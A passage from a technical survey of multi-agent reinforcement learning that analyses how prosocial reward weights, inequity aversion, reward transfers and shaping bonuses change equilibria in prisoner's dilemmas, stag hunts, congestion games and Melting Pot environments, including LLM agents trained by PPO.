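*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) proves a more limited result for rewards learned from preferences between recorded episodes. The policy learned from the sum of the agents' learned rewards is an ε-equilibrium under the true preferences, with ε = 2nε_r/(1 − γ), where n is the number of agents, ε_r is the error in the learned rewards and γ is the discount factor. The bound can be loose, since ε is 8 with four agents, γ = 0.99 and a reward error of 0.01. It also gives no guarantee for agents that each maximize their own learned reward rather than the sum.

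## How caring about other agents' rewards changes a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each agent has its own reward, so a designer who wants cooperation has to create a shared interest. One way is to train each agent i on r_i + w·r_j, where r_i and r_j are the two agents' task rewards and w is the prosocial weight. At w = 0 the agents are selfish, and at w = 1 both receive the sum of the two rewards. The designer doesn't need to know which behavior counts as cooperative, as they would with a bonus tied to an action or a state. A large enough weight often makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection can remain one too, and in some games the weight creates a bad equilibrium that selfish agents would avoid.

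### Two thresholds

With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaped rewards are as follows.

| Agent's action | Partner's action | Task rewards (agent, partner) | Agent's shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | R, R | (1 + w)R |
| C | D | S, T | S + wT |
| D | C | T, S | T + wS |
| D | D | P, P | (1 + w)P |

Cooperating is a best response to a cooperator when (1 + w)R ≥ T + wS, and to a defector when S + wT ≥ (1 + w)P. Solving each inequality for w gives

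w ≥ w_C = (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator, and

w ≥ w_D = (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector.

Each threshold is what the agent gives up by cooperating divided by what its partner gains. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up T − R, and its partner gains R − S. An agent that cooperates with a defector gives up P − S, and its partner gains T − P. Only the part of the partner's reward that the agent can influence matters here. This is why, in an earlier example, giving an agent an extra 2 whenever its partner cooperated did not change the one-shot dilemma's equilibria, while giving it a share of its partner's reward can change them.

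The weight w applies to the partner's task reward, r_j. If each agent cared about the other's shaped reward instead, agent i's shaped reward would be u_i = r_i + w·u_j, with u_j = r_j + w·u_i. Substituting the second equation into the first gives u_i = (r_i + w·r_j)/(1 − w²). For w below 1, this is a positive multiple of the original formula, so the incentives are the same.

### Three prisoner's dilemmas

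The two thresholds are equal when T + S = R + P. If T + S is larger than R + P, w_C is higher than w_D, and if it is smaller, w_D is higher. These two cases lead to different kinds of games at weights between the thresholds.

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | w_C | w_D | Equilibria in pure strategies between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | None in between: the game flips at 1/3 |
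| (5, 3, 1, 0) | 2/3 | 1/4 | One agent cooperates and the other defects |
| (4, 3, 2, 0) | 1/3 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |

With payoffs (4, 3, 1, 0), cooperating always lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Whatever the partner does, defecting is therefore better if the agent gives its partner's reward a weight below 1/3, and cooperating is better if the weight is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the agents are indifferent, and every joint action is an equilibrium.

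Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, produced nearly the same incentives with a different method. Each agent reports how much better or worse than expected a step turned out for it, and the other agents add the average of these reports to their own rewards. When they tested this on the dilemma above with two Q-learners, one agent's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 became 1.11, 3.11, −1.90 and 0.10. Cooperating was then better by 2 whatever the partner did, the same advantage as at w = 1. The agents defected early in training and later learned to cooperate.

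With payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0), a weight of 0.5 lies between the thresholds. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 4.5 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. Each agent therefore does best by doing the opposite of its partner, as it did with an intermediate bonus for cooperating. The two pure equilibria are again very unequal, giving the defector a task reward of 5 and the cooperator 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent cooperates with probability 2/3 and earns about 2.56 from the task on average. All three equilibria have a higher total task reward than mutual defection, which yields 2, but a lower one than mutual cooperation, which yields 6.

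With payoffs (4, 3, 2, 0), a weight of 0.5 on the partner's reward gives an agent 4.5 for cooperating with a cooperator and 4 for defecting against one. Against a defector, it gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Each agent therefore does best by matching its partner, which turns the social dilemma into a coordination problem. Cooperating is the better choice only if the partner cooperates with probability above 2/3, so two learners that begin by choosing at random tend to drift toward defection. At a weight of 0.6, the required probability falls to 1/2. At weights slightly above 0.6, learners that start at random have a reason to cooperate, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

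These thresholds are for a single round. In the repeated dilemma with a temptation of 5 and γ = 0.9, two Pavlov players are just short of an equilibrium without a prosocial weight. With a weight of w, cooperating for two rounds earns 5.7(1 + w), and defecting once earns 5 + 0.9(1 + w). Mutual Pavlov becomes an equilibrium when w reaches 1/24 (about 0.04), while mutual cooperation in the one-shot game requires 2/3. Always defecting remains an equilibrium until w passes 1/4, so learners can still end up there at low weights.

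The agents' weights can also differ. Suppose only agent 1 has a prosocial weight, and that weight is above both thresholds. Agent 1 then cooperates, and its selfish partner defects. With payoffs (4, 3, 1, 0), agent 1's task reward falls from 1 to 0 and its partner's rises from 1 to 4. This outcome is worse for a designer who controls only agent 1 and cares about that agent's own task reward.

### When full sharing leaves only mutual cooperation

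At w = 1 each agent receives the team's total: 2R if both cooperate, T + S if one does and 2P if neither does. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium exactly when

2R > T + S > 2P,

which means that each additional cooperator raises the total.

If T + S exceeds 2R, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium even when agents fully share rewards. With payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (7, 3, 1, 0), the total is 7 when only one agent cooperates and 6 when both do, so an agent with fully shared reward defects against a cooperator. This outcome meets the designer's goal if only the total matters, but before sharing, the defector's payoff is 7 and the cooperator's is 0.

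If T + S is at most 2P, mutual defection remains an equilibrium even at w = 1, where the agents have identical interests. With payoffs (4, 3, 2.5, 0), the total is 6 if both agents cooperate, 4 if one does and 5 if neither does. Both would gain by switching to cooperation together, but neither gains by switching first, since that lowers the total by 1. The payoffs (4, 3, 2, 0) are the borderline case, because the total is 4 whether one agent cooperates or neither does. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but an agent loses nothing by leaving it.

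### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even for selfish agents, but it is risky. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can forage for mushrooms. Foraging is safe, and hunting alone goes badly. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define the game by an ordering which, with hunting as cooperation and foraging as defection, is

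R > T ≥ P > S.

Because R exceeds T, w_C is negative, so hunting is the best response to a hunter at any weight of zero or more. Foraging is a selfish agent's best response to a forager. The difficulty is therefore equilibrium selection. Garrido-Merchán lists this among the known failures of independent learning, in which noisy learners settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one with the highest rewards. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner that picks each action half the time.

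Peysakhovich and Lerer model the agents as holding beliefs. Each agent expects its partner to hunt with some probability p, plays its best response, and raises or lowers p after seeing what the partner did. An agent with prosocial weight w prefers to hunt when p is above

p* = [(P − S) − w(T − P)] / [(1 + w)(R + P − T − S)].

If both agents' beliefs start above their thresholds, both hunt, which raises both beliefs, and they keep hunting. If both beliefs start below, the agents forage forever. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on which belief crosses its threshold first. With a lower p*, more starting points lead both agents to hunt the stag. The table gives p* for two sets of payoffs.

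| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 1, −1) | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 1, −2) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

In the game with payoffs (3, 4, 1, −1), p* reaches zero at w = 1. With any larger weight, hunting is strictly better whatever the other agent does, so mutual foraging is no longer an equilibrium.

### Why one prosocial agent can be enough

Once an agent hunts regardless of its beliefs, a selfish partner that keeps learning will learn to hunt too, because hunting now earns it R and foraging earns only T, which is smaller. This is the core of Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem that, if either agent is made prosocial enough, learning can settle only on joint hunting. In the long run, the prosocial agent earns R instead of P, so it doesn't sacrifice its own reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer extend the result to symmetric two-agent games with more actions,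 if every pair of actions forms a stag hunt.

The weight needed to make hunting the better choice against a forager is w_D = (P − S)/(T − P), which requires that a forager do better when its partner hunts than when its partner forages. If T = P, a lone hunter's effort does nothing for its partner, and no finite weight is enough. The theorem still covers this case because Peysakhovich and Lerer weight the agent's own reward by 1 − α and its partner's by α, so α = 1 describes an agent that ignores its own reward. They mostly consider values of α up to 0.5, which is equivalent to w = 1. An agent with a higher α may accept a loss larger than its partner's gain.

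The matrix experiments used T = P = 1 and R = 2, with several values of S and either w = 0 or w = 1. A selfish agent's p* is then (1 − S)/(2 − S), which is above 1/2 whenever S is negative. At w = 1, p* is half as large, so it stays below 1/2 however bad it is to hunt alone. A fully prosocial agent therefore does better by hunting even when its partner is equally likely to hunt or not, though the lower p* does not guarantee joint hunting. In training with policy gradients, selfish pairs did badly as the risk grew. Pairs with one prosocial agent reached joint hunting almost as often as pairs with two, although neither arrangement succeeded every time.

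With more agents, making only one of them prosocial is often not enough. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents each choose a single action and play the stag hunt with all their neighbors. When four agents were connected only to a fifth in the center, making the central agent prosocial helped greatly. When all five were connected to each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. The payoffs suggest that the number of neighbors explains the difference. If hunting alone yields 0, a selfish agent has reason to hunt only if at least half its neighbors do. Each outer agent in the first network has only the central agent as a neighbor, so that agent's choice is enough. In the fully connected network each agent has four neighbors, so it needs at least two of them to hunt.

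Even making every agent prosocial failed in the weak-link game. Five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives a multiple of the group's lowest effort minus its own effort. Suppose everyone chooses 2. An agent that alone raises its effort to 3 loses 1, because the lowest effort is still 2. The other agents gain nothing, so giving weight to their rewards doesn't offset that loss.

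Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained neural networks on four games with longer sequences of moves:

- In the Markov Stag Hunt, two agents on a 5-by-5 grid collect plants worth 1 or step onto a moving stag, which is worth 5 to each if they arrive together and costs an agent that arrives alone.
- In Harvest, a young plant is worth 1 to the agent that picks it, and a mature one is worth 2 to both agents.
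- In Escalation, the agents earn points by stepping together along a path of marked squares. If one leaves the path, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak.
- Escalation Pong has similar incentives in a version of the Atari game, which the agents learned from the screen's pixels.

Prosocial rewards generally raised payoffs. Making only one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. Agents moving at random in Harvest often pick a mature plant by luck, and once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, which usually meets it alone during early exploration, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. When both are prosocial, each also has a reason to join the hunt to spare its partner the penalty for meeting the stag alone. The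 two games have much the same kinds of equilibria, but untrained agents find the good one by chance more often in Harvest.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also identify some drawbacks. Including rewards that an agent barely influences in its own reward adds noise and can slow its learning. If the partner doesn't adapt enough to learn to hunt, the agent does better by staying selfish. If part of the game is a social dilemma rather than a stag hunt, the partner may exploit the agent.

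### Larger groups and the selfishness level

With more than two agents, the weight applies to the sum of the others' rewards. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use this to measure how far a game's individual incentives are from the common good. They add α times the group's total reward to each agent's own reward. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some pure Nash equilibrium also maximizes the total (strictly, the infimum of such values). Since the total includes the agent's own reward, a level of α corresponds to a prosocial weight of

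w = α/(1 + α).

To find the level, Apt and Schäfer take an outcome with the highest total and consider every deviation from it that benefits the deviating agent. For each deviation, they divide the agent's gain by the group's loss. The largest ratio is the α needed to stabilize that outcome. If several outcomes share the highest total, the level is the smallest of their α values. In the dilemma with payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0), a defector gains 2 and the total falls from 6 to 5, so the level is 2, which again corresponds to w = 2/3.

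The level depends only on w_C. The dilemmas with payoffs (4, 3, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 2, 0) both have a level of 1/2, or w = 1/3. At weights just above this, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of the first game, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the second. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but rejected this because the resulting level is often infinite. In one of their examples, two agents each get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium at any α, since neither agent can raise either reward by switching alone. Their measure therefore gives the weight needed to make a good outcome an equilibrium, which may not be enough to lead learners to it.

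Adding agents can make a dilemma easier or harder. In an n-agent prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs an agent c and gives b to each of the others, the selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). This corresponds to a weight on the others' rewards of w = c/(b(n − 1)), which falls as n grows. In a public goods game, agents contribute to a pot that is multiplied by k and split equally. An agent that withholds 1 gains 1 − k/n, and the others together lose k(n − 1)/n. The required weight is therefore (n − k)/(k(n − 1)) for k no larger than n, and it rises with n when k is greater than 1.

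| Number of agents | Prisoner's dilemma (b = 3, c = 1) | Public goods (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.66 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent added to the group also benefits from cooperation. In the public goods game, a contribution produces the same total however many agents share it, so the contributor gets back a smaller share as the group grows.

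Some games have an infinite level, although this can overstate the problem. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each agent takes a share x_i of a resource and earns x_i times the fraction left over. The total reward is highest when the agents together take half. If one agent then takes a little more, ε, it gains in proportion to ε, while the group loses only ε². The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no weight below 1 makes the best outcome an equilibrium. But the agents can come close to the highest total. With two agents, it is an equilibrium for each to take 1/(3 + w). Their combined reward is 0.222 at w = 0 and 0.245 at w = 0.5, which is 98% of the maximum of 0.25.

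### Measuring the weight in Markov social dilemmas

The same calculation works for agents that trade rewards among themselves, with no outside source of payment. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), agents commit in advance to give away fixed proportions of their future rewards. If each of n agents keeps a share s and splits the rest equally among the others, then, up to a scaling that doesn't affect its choices, its prosocial weight is

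w = (1 − s)/[(n − 1)s].

If each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its own reward and shares the rest, s = 1/n is full sharing. The self-interest level is the largest s that resolves the dilemma, so a high value means an easy dilemma, whereas a high selfishness level means a hard one.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) extend this to stochastic games in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They count a dilemma as resolved only when each agent prefers a cooperative policy whatever the others do. With two agents, this requires w to exceed both w_C and w_D. The largest share of its reward an agent can keep is 3/4 with payoffs (4, 3, 1, 0) and 3/5 with (5, 3, 1, 0). The game with payoffs (4, 3, 2, 0) narrowly fails their definition of a dilemma, which requires every switch to cooperation to raise the total payoff.

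No one can compute these thresholds directly in a large game, so Willis and colleagues estimate them by training agents. They first train selfish agents, adding them to the game one at a time, and then lower s in steps as training continues. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward isn't statistically worse than the best total at any s. By starting from selfish policies, they test whether s is low enough to move agents out of a bad equilibrium.

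They ran this with five random seeds on three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments:

| Game | Problem | Self-interest level | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents | Apples stop regrowing in a patch that agents strip bare | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up, 7 agents | Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
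| Externality Mushrooms, 5 agents | Some mushrooms reward the eater and others reward the group | Not a dilemma | – |

In Commons Harvest, the average total rose abruptly, from 295 apples at a weight of 0.33 to 540 at 0.40. In Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward came from its share of the others' rewards.

The estimates depend on how the agents learn as well as on the game. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone, a weight slightly below the estimated range also led to cooperation, though more slowly. This may be because escaping a selfish equilibrium takes more weight than avoiding one, as it does with payoffs (4, 3, 2, 0). The estimates also use the best result found in training as their benchmark, which can fall short of the true optimum. In Commons Harvest, a single trained agent harvested more than seven cooperative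 agents combined, so with fully shared reward all seven would have done better if six had stayed out of the way.

Sharing rewards didn't help in Externality Mushrooms, a game that resembles a social dilemma. Each mushroom an agent eats causes more of the same kind to grow, so an agent that eats the kind that benefits the group gains later, when the others eat the new ones. Selfish agents trained together from the start didn't learn this because the benefit arrives many steps later. They settled on a poor outcome, even though each could have done better by changing only its own behavior. A prosocial weight isn't designed to fix this kind of learning failure.

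### When altruism creates a bad equilibrium

All the thresholds so far depend on the assumption that an agent's cooperation helps its partner, or at least does no harm. In a congestion game, where a resource becomes worse for each user as more agents use it, an agent can hurt others by switching to the better option, so a prosocial weight discourages the switch.

Suppose two drivers each have their own road, and driving either road takes 10 minutes if one car uses it and 20 minutes if both do. Either driver can instead take the other's road, which adds a 13-minute detour. Each trip takes 10 minutes if both drivers use their own roads and 23 minutes if they swap.

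A selfish driver always does better on its own road. When both drivers take detours, a driver that switches back to its own road, which the other is using, shortens its trip from 23 minutes to 20 but lengthens the other's from 23 to 33. At w = 0.5, the driver counts that 10-minute delay as 5 minutes, which is more than the 3 it would save, so it stays on the detour. For any weight of at least 0.3, both drivers taking detours is therefore an equilibrium, with a total of 46 minutes. Selfish drivers have only the equilibrium with a total of 20. The detour equilibrium remains even under full sharing, because a driver that switches back alone raises the total from 46 to 53.

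*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) shows how bad this can get. When agents have costs instead of rewards, the price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The table gives the worst-case price of anarchy across all games in each class, with the same weight for all agents. The figures for both kinds of congestion game come from earlier work by Caragiannis and colleagues.

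| Class of games | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion games with linear costs | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| The same, if every agent picks one resource from a common list (pure equilibria) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Cost sharing among 10 agents | 10 | 20 | No limit |

In a cost-sharing game, all the users of a facility split its fixed cost. Suppose ten agents share a facility that costs 15 when another costs only 1. A selfish agent switches, since it would pay 1 instead of 1.5. But switching raises the other nine agents' total cost by 1.5, so an agent that puts a weight of 0.5 on their costs stays, even though everyone would pay less if all ten switched together.

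These figures describe the worst equilibrium, and the best one tends to improve as w rises. For linear congestion games, Chen and colleagues prove that the total cost of the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + w) times the optimum, a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as w rises from 0 to 1. An agent that cares about the group has less reason to leave a good outcome, but also less reason to leave a bad one if leaving on its own would hurt others. Whether the weight helps therefore depends on which equilibrium the agents reach.

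The results also change when each agent is a negligible part of the traffic. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) cites a proof that the price of anarchy then falls as the agents become more altruistic. But Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, shows that mixing completely altruistic drivers with completely selfish ones, such as benevolent self-driving cars with human commuters, can make congestion worse than if everyone were selfish. The result concerns series-parallel networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side. The worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, disappears as the altruistic share approaches zero or one, and grows with how steeply delays rise with traffic. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel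 Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for the conditions under which altruists in such a mixture are guaranteed to reduce congestion.

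## What agents learn when they are rewarded for cooperating

A cooperative reward can produce cooperation in training either by creating a cooperative equilibrium that the task lacks or by leading the agents to one that the task already has. The difference matters when the designer removes the reward or when the agents meet selfish partners. Experiments usually measure how often agents cooperate or how much task reward they collect. Neither measurement shows whether an agent could have earned more by defecting.

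### Inequity aversion

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained agents that lose reward when the group's rewards are unequal. They used groups of five in two grid games, Cleanup and Harvest, which work like the Clean Up and Commons Harvest games in the previous section. Agents must clean up waste for apples to grow in Cleanup and avoid stripping patches bare in Harvest. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and an agent can give up 1 to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

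Agent i trains on

u_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0),

where r_i is its task reward, N is the number of agents and the sums run over the other agents j. The weight α penalizes an agent for being behind, a simple model of envy, and β penalizes it for being ahead, a model of guilt. Each e is a running total that discounts older rewards: at every step, e_i becomes γλe_i + r_i, where λ is a number the designer chooses. The running total is necessary because agents rarely eat apples at the same moment. It also makes the penalties larger than the weights suggest. If γλ is 0.975, an agent that keeps earning 1 more per step than the others ends up 40 ahead, so a β of 0.05 costs it 2 per step.

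The learner was A3C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, and the strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. Without the added terms, A3C agents did badly in both games. Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup, where two of the five agents cleaned consistently and the group's task reward rose. But this required a large share of guilty agents, because selfish ones could exploit them. Envy didn't help in Cleanup. In Harvest, one envious agent in five was enough, because it fined agents that took too many apples. At α = 5, the envious agent loses 1.25 reward per step for each point by which another agent is ahead, so it can quickly recover the 1 point it gives up to issue a fine. The four selfish agents kept their original reward functions, but the fines changed their best responses. Hughes and colleagues scored the groups on the task's own reward, which includes fines. The group ate many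 more apples but lost a huge amount of reward to fines.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and without the running totals, guilt lowers the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 4 to 4 − 4β, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when β is at least 1/4. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any weights, because equal payoffs cause neither guilt nor envy, and envy further lowers the reward for cooperating alone.

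In the grid games, it is unclear whether the formula created the cooperative outcomes or only helped agents find them. Harvest already allows fines, so restraint backed by fines might be an equilibrium of the original game. One experiment suggests that learning played a large part. Delaying the inequity penalties eliminated their benefit, even though a delay changes the timing of an agent's added reward much more than its total.

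### Evolved rewards and payments between agents

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used evolution to choose the added reward for the same two games. A neural network with two hidden units calculated each agent's added reward from the running totals of all five players. A population of 50 agents learned with V-Trace, another actor-critic method, while an evolutionary process copied and mutated the more successful networks.

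Without added reward, the groups scored about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Giving each agent its own reward network, selected for that agent's task reward, didn't help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. A network that makes its agent clean is at a disadvantage against one that lets its agent pick apples. When all five players shared a network, selected for the group's total task reward, they did as well as the hand-tuned inequity-averse agents. But these players always played with partners who had the same added reward, so the results don't show whether a selfish agent would have done better among them.

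In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents give rewards to each other. Each agent trains on its own task reward plus the rewards it receives from others. The rewards an agent gives depend on what it observes and what the other agents do. It adjusts them to increase its own task return after the recipients have learned from them, minus a penalty for the amount it gives. All agents learn their policies by policy gradient, and in the Cleanup game they also use a critic.

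In the Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. A selfish agent has no reason to pull it. Agents could also give each other rewards of up to 2, and a reward above 1 makes pulling the lever a best response. Counting only the task's own rewards, pairs learned to collect close to the maximum total of 9, and groups of three, which needed two agents at the lever, came close to their maximum of 8. The lever-pullers were still receiving rewards from other agents at the end of training, so the new equilibrium continued to depend on those rewards.

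In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that could give each other rewards learned to cooperate. When one of them instead faced an ordinary learner that couldn't give rewards, the ordinary learner received rewards and cooperated, while the agent giving them defected. The pair's total task reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation, and the ordinary learner received the game's worst task payoff.

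In a small version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other picked nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. Yang and colleagues reported that ordinary actor-critic agents failed to divide the work this way. But *D3C* (2020) reported that in the same setting, agents trained with A2C, a standard actor-critic method, reached the maximum total reward without giving each other rewards. Yang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that rewards between agents were necessary.

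### Taking turns in an energy market

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies households whose software agents decide when to run appliances. Electricity costs more when demand is high. In one example, two households prefer the same start time. If both use it, each pays $500. If one moves to the other half of the day, its cost is $550, including $300 for inconvenience, and the other pays $250. The household that moves is $50 worse off, but the total falls from $1,000 to $800. If they took turns moving, each would have an average cost of $400.

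A simplified game keeps this structure. Both agents pay 1 if both stay at the preferred time. If only one moves, it pays 1 + p and the other pays 0, and if both move, each pays 2 + p. The inconvenience p is between 0 and 1. The game repeats with discount factor γ, and Perera and colleagues concentrate on three policies:

- "Always stay" keeps the preferred time.
- "Stay first" starts at the preferred time and then copies the other agent's last action.
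- "Move first" starts by moving and then copies in the same way.

When a stay-first agent meets a move-first agent, they take turns. The discounted average loss per round is (1 + p)/(1 + γ) for the agent that moves first and γ times that for the other. Each agent loses 1 per round if both always stay, so turn-taking is an equilibrium when p is below γ.

When agents take turns, the added reward raises each agent's discounted average by Ω(1 − γ). With Ω = 100 and γ = 0.51, this is 49, which is large compared with the game's costs of around 1. Perera and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a population model in which more successful policies spread. At p = 0.5 and γ = 0.51, most populations without the added reward ended up staying at the preferred time. With it, they converged to turn-taking.

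Perera and colleagues conclude that the bonus leaves the pure equilibria unchanged. Among these three policies, that is correct when p is below γ. With or without the bonus, the pure equilibria are for both agents to always stay or for them to take turns in either order. They also list two stay-first agents as an equilibrium, but when p is below γ, either agent would gain by moving first. The bonus does change the mixed equilibrium between stay first and move first. Based on the payoffs, each agent plays stay first with probability 99.7% without the bonus and 51% with it. This explains the different outcomes, because without the bonus, moving first is worthwhile only against a partner that is almost certain to stay first, so turn-taking rarely starts.

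When p is above γ, turn-taking is not an equilibrium of the original game, but the bonus makes it one, so the bonus does more than affect which equilibrium the agents select. At p = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, for example, an agent that moves first has a cost of about 1.15 and could lower it to 1 by always staying. Perera and colleagues report that at p = 0.5 the agents' original costs can fall by about 25%, even for very low discount factors. At those discount factors, the reduction comes from an equilibrium that exists only because of the bonus.

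They also trained two policy-gradient agents in a fuller model of the market, where the bonus is Ω × (cost of cooperation)/(total cost). The cost of cooperation is how much more an agent paid than it would have paid by responding optimally to the other's demand. An agent receives the bonus only when both agents' costs are below their recent averages. The training signal gave the bonus a weight of 99% and the actual cost a weight of 1%. With one appliance each, the agents learned to take turns, and their actual costs fell. With two appliances each, the original game had a good and a bad equilibrium, and the bonus led the agents to select the good one more often.

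Free-riding appears when only one agent has the bonus, because that agent is more likely to move first. At p = 0.5 and γ = 0.51, the agent that moves first has an average cost of 0.993, and the other has an average cost of 0.507. Both costs are below the 1 each agent would have without turn-taking, but almost all the benefit goes to the agent without the bonus. If γ were below p, the agent moving first would have a cost above 1. Perera and colleagues' claim that adopters face no structural penalty therefore holds only if p is below γ.

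### Language models in a prisoner's dilemma

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each episode had 20 rounds, and the models answered with a single letter each round. They learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method.

Some runs paired an ordinary learner, which updated its policy after every episode, with a "shaper", which updated only after five. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and learned to maximize its total reward over all five episodes, so training rewarded it for influencing what its partner learned. In the cooperative version of the game, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation, raising it from 3 to 6.

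| Pair | Version | First agent's reward per round | Second agent's reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and ordinary learner | Original | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Two ordinary learners | Cooperative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and ordinary learner | Cooperative | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper's reward of 5.88 is calculated from the altered payoffs. With the original payoffs, it would have been about 3, because nearly every round ended in mutual cooperation.

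Mutual defection remains the only one-shot equilibrium under the altered payoff. The shaper now prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, but its partner still does better by defecting whatever the shaper does. In repeated play, the shaper can influence its partner by making its own cooperation depend on its partner's. It used this influence to exploit its partner under the original payoffs, but with the higher payoff it earned more by cooperating with its partner than by exploiting it.

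Neither the altered payoff nor the shaper's training method seems to have been enough alone. It is also unclear whether the cooperation was an equilibrium. If both agents could track the round number, each would gain by defecting in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first. But the ordinary learner saw only the previous round's actions, so it couldn't learn to defect just at the end.

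Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both agents' payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. This is the usual risk in a prisoner's dilemma when only one agent's reward includes the other's payoff.

In a stag hunt, the shaper needed no extra reward. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on the safe action, for an average reward of 1.30, while pairs with a shaper learned to hunt together and earned 3.96 each. The game was the same, so the shaper's training changed only which equilibrium the players reached.

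### Rewarding a good reputation

Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule to improve structured cooperation*, placed Q-learners on a square lattice, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbors. Mutual cooperation pays 1, defecting against a cooperator pays b, which is between 1 and 2, and everything else pays 0. The agents learned from

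(1 − β)π + βR,

where π is the agent's payoff as a share of the maximum and R is its reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. Reputation rises by 0.01 whenever the agent cooperates and falls by 0.01 whenever it defects.

An agent collects the reputation term in every round, so the term acts as a plain bonus and can change best responses, although Du and colleagues describe the shaping as guiding learning without changing the underlying game. Compared with defecting, cooperating once leaves an agent's reputation 0.02 higher in that round and in later ones, until reputation reaches its limit. At γ = 0.95, this is worth up to 0.4β. With b = 1.05, defecting adds at most 0.048(1 − β) to the payoff term. If the other agents' actions stay fixed, cooperating can therefore be the better choice once β is above about 0.11. Using the discounted change in reputation as the added reward, without reducing the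 weight on payoffs, would have left the equilibria unchanged.

The share of cooperators, measured over the last 5,000 of 100,000 rounds, rose with β. This share measures behavior and doesn't depend on either reward. Cooperation stayed low when the learning rate was close to zero and collapsed when γ was close to 1. The incentives alone don't explain the collapse, because a higher γ makes a lasting reputation more valuable. The agents must have failed to learn the behavior that the incentives favored.

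### When the game's rewards change

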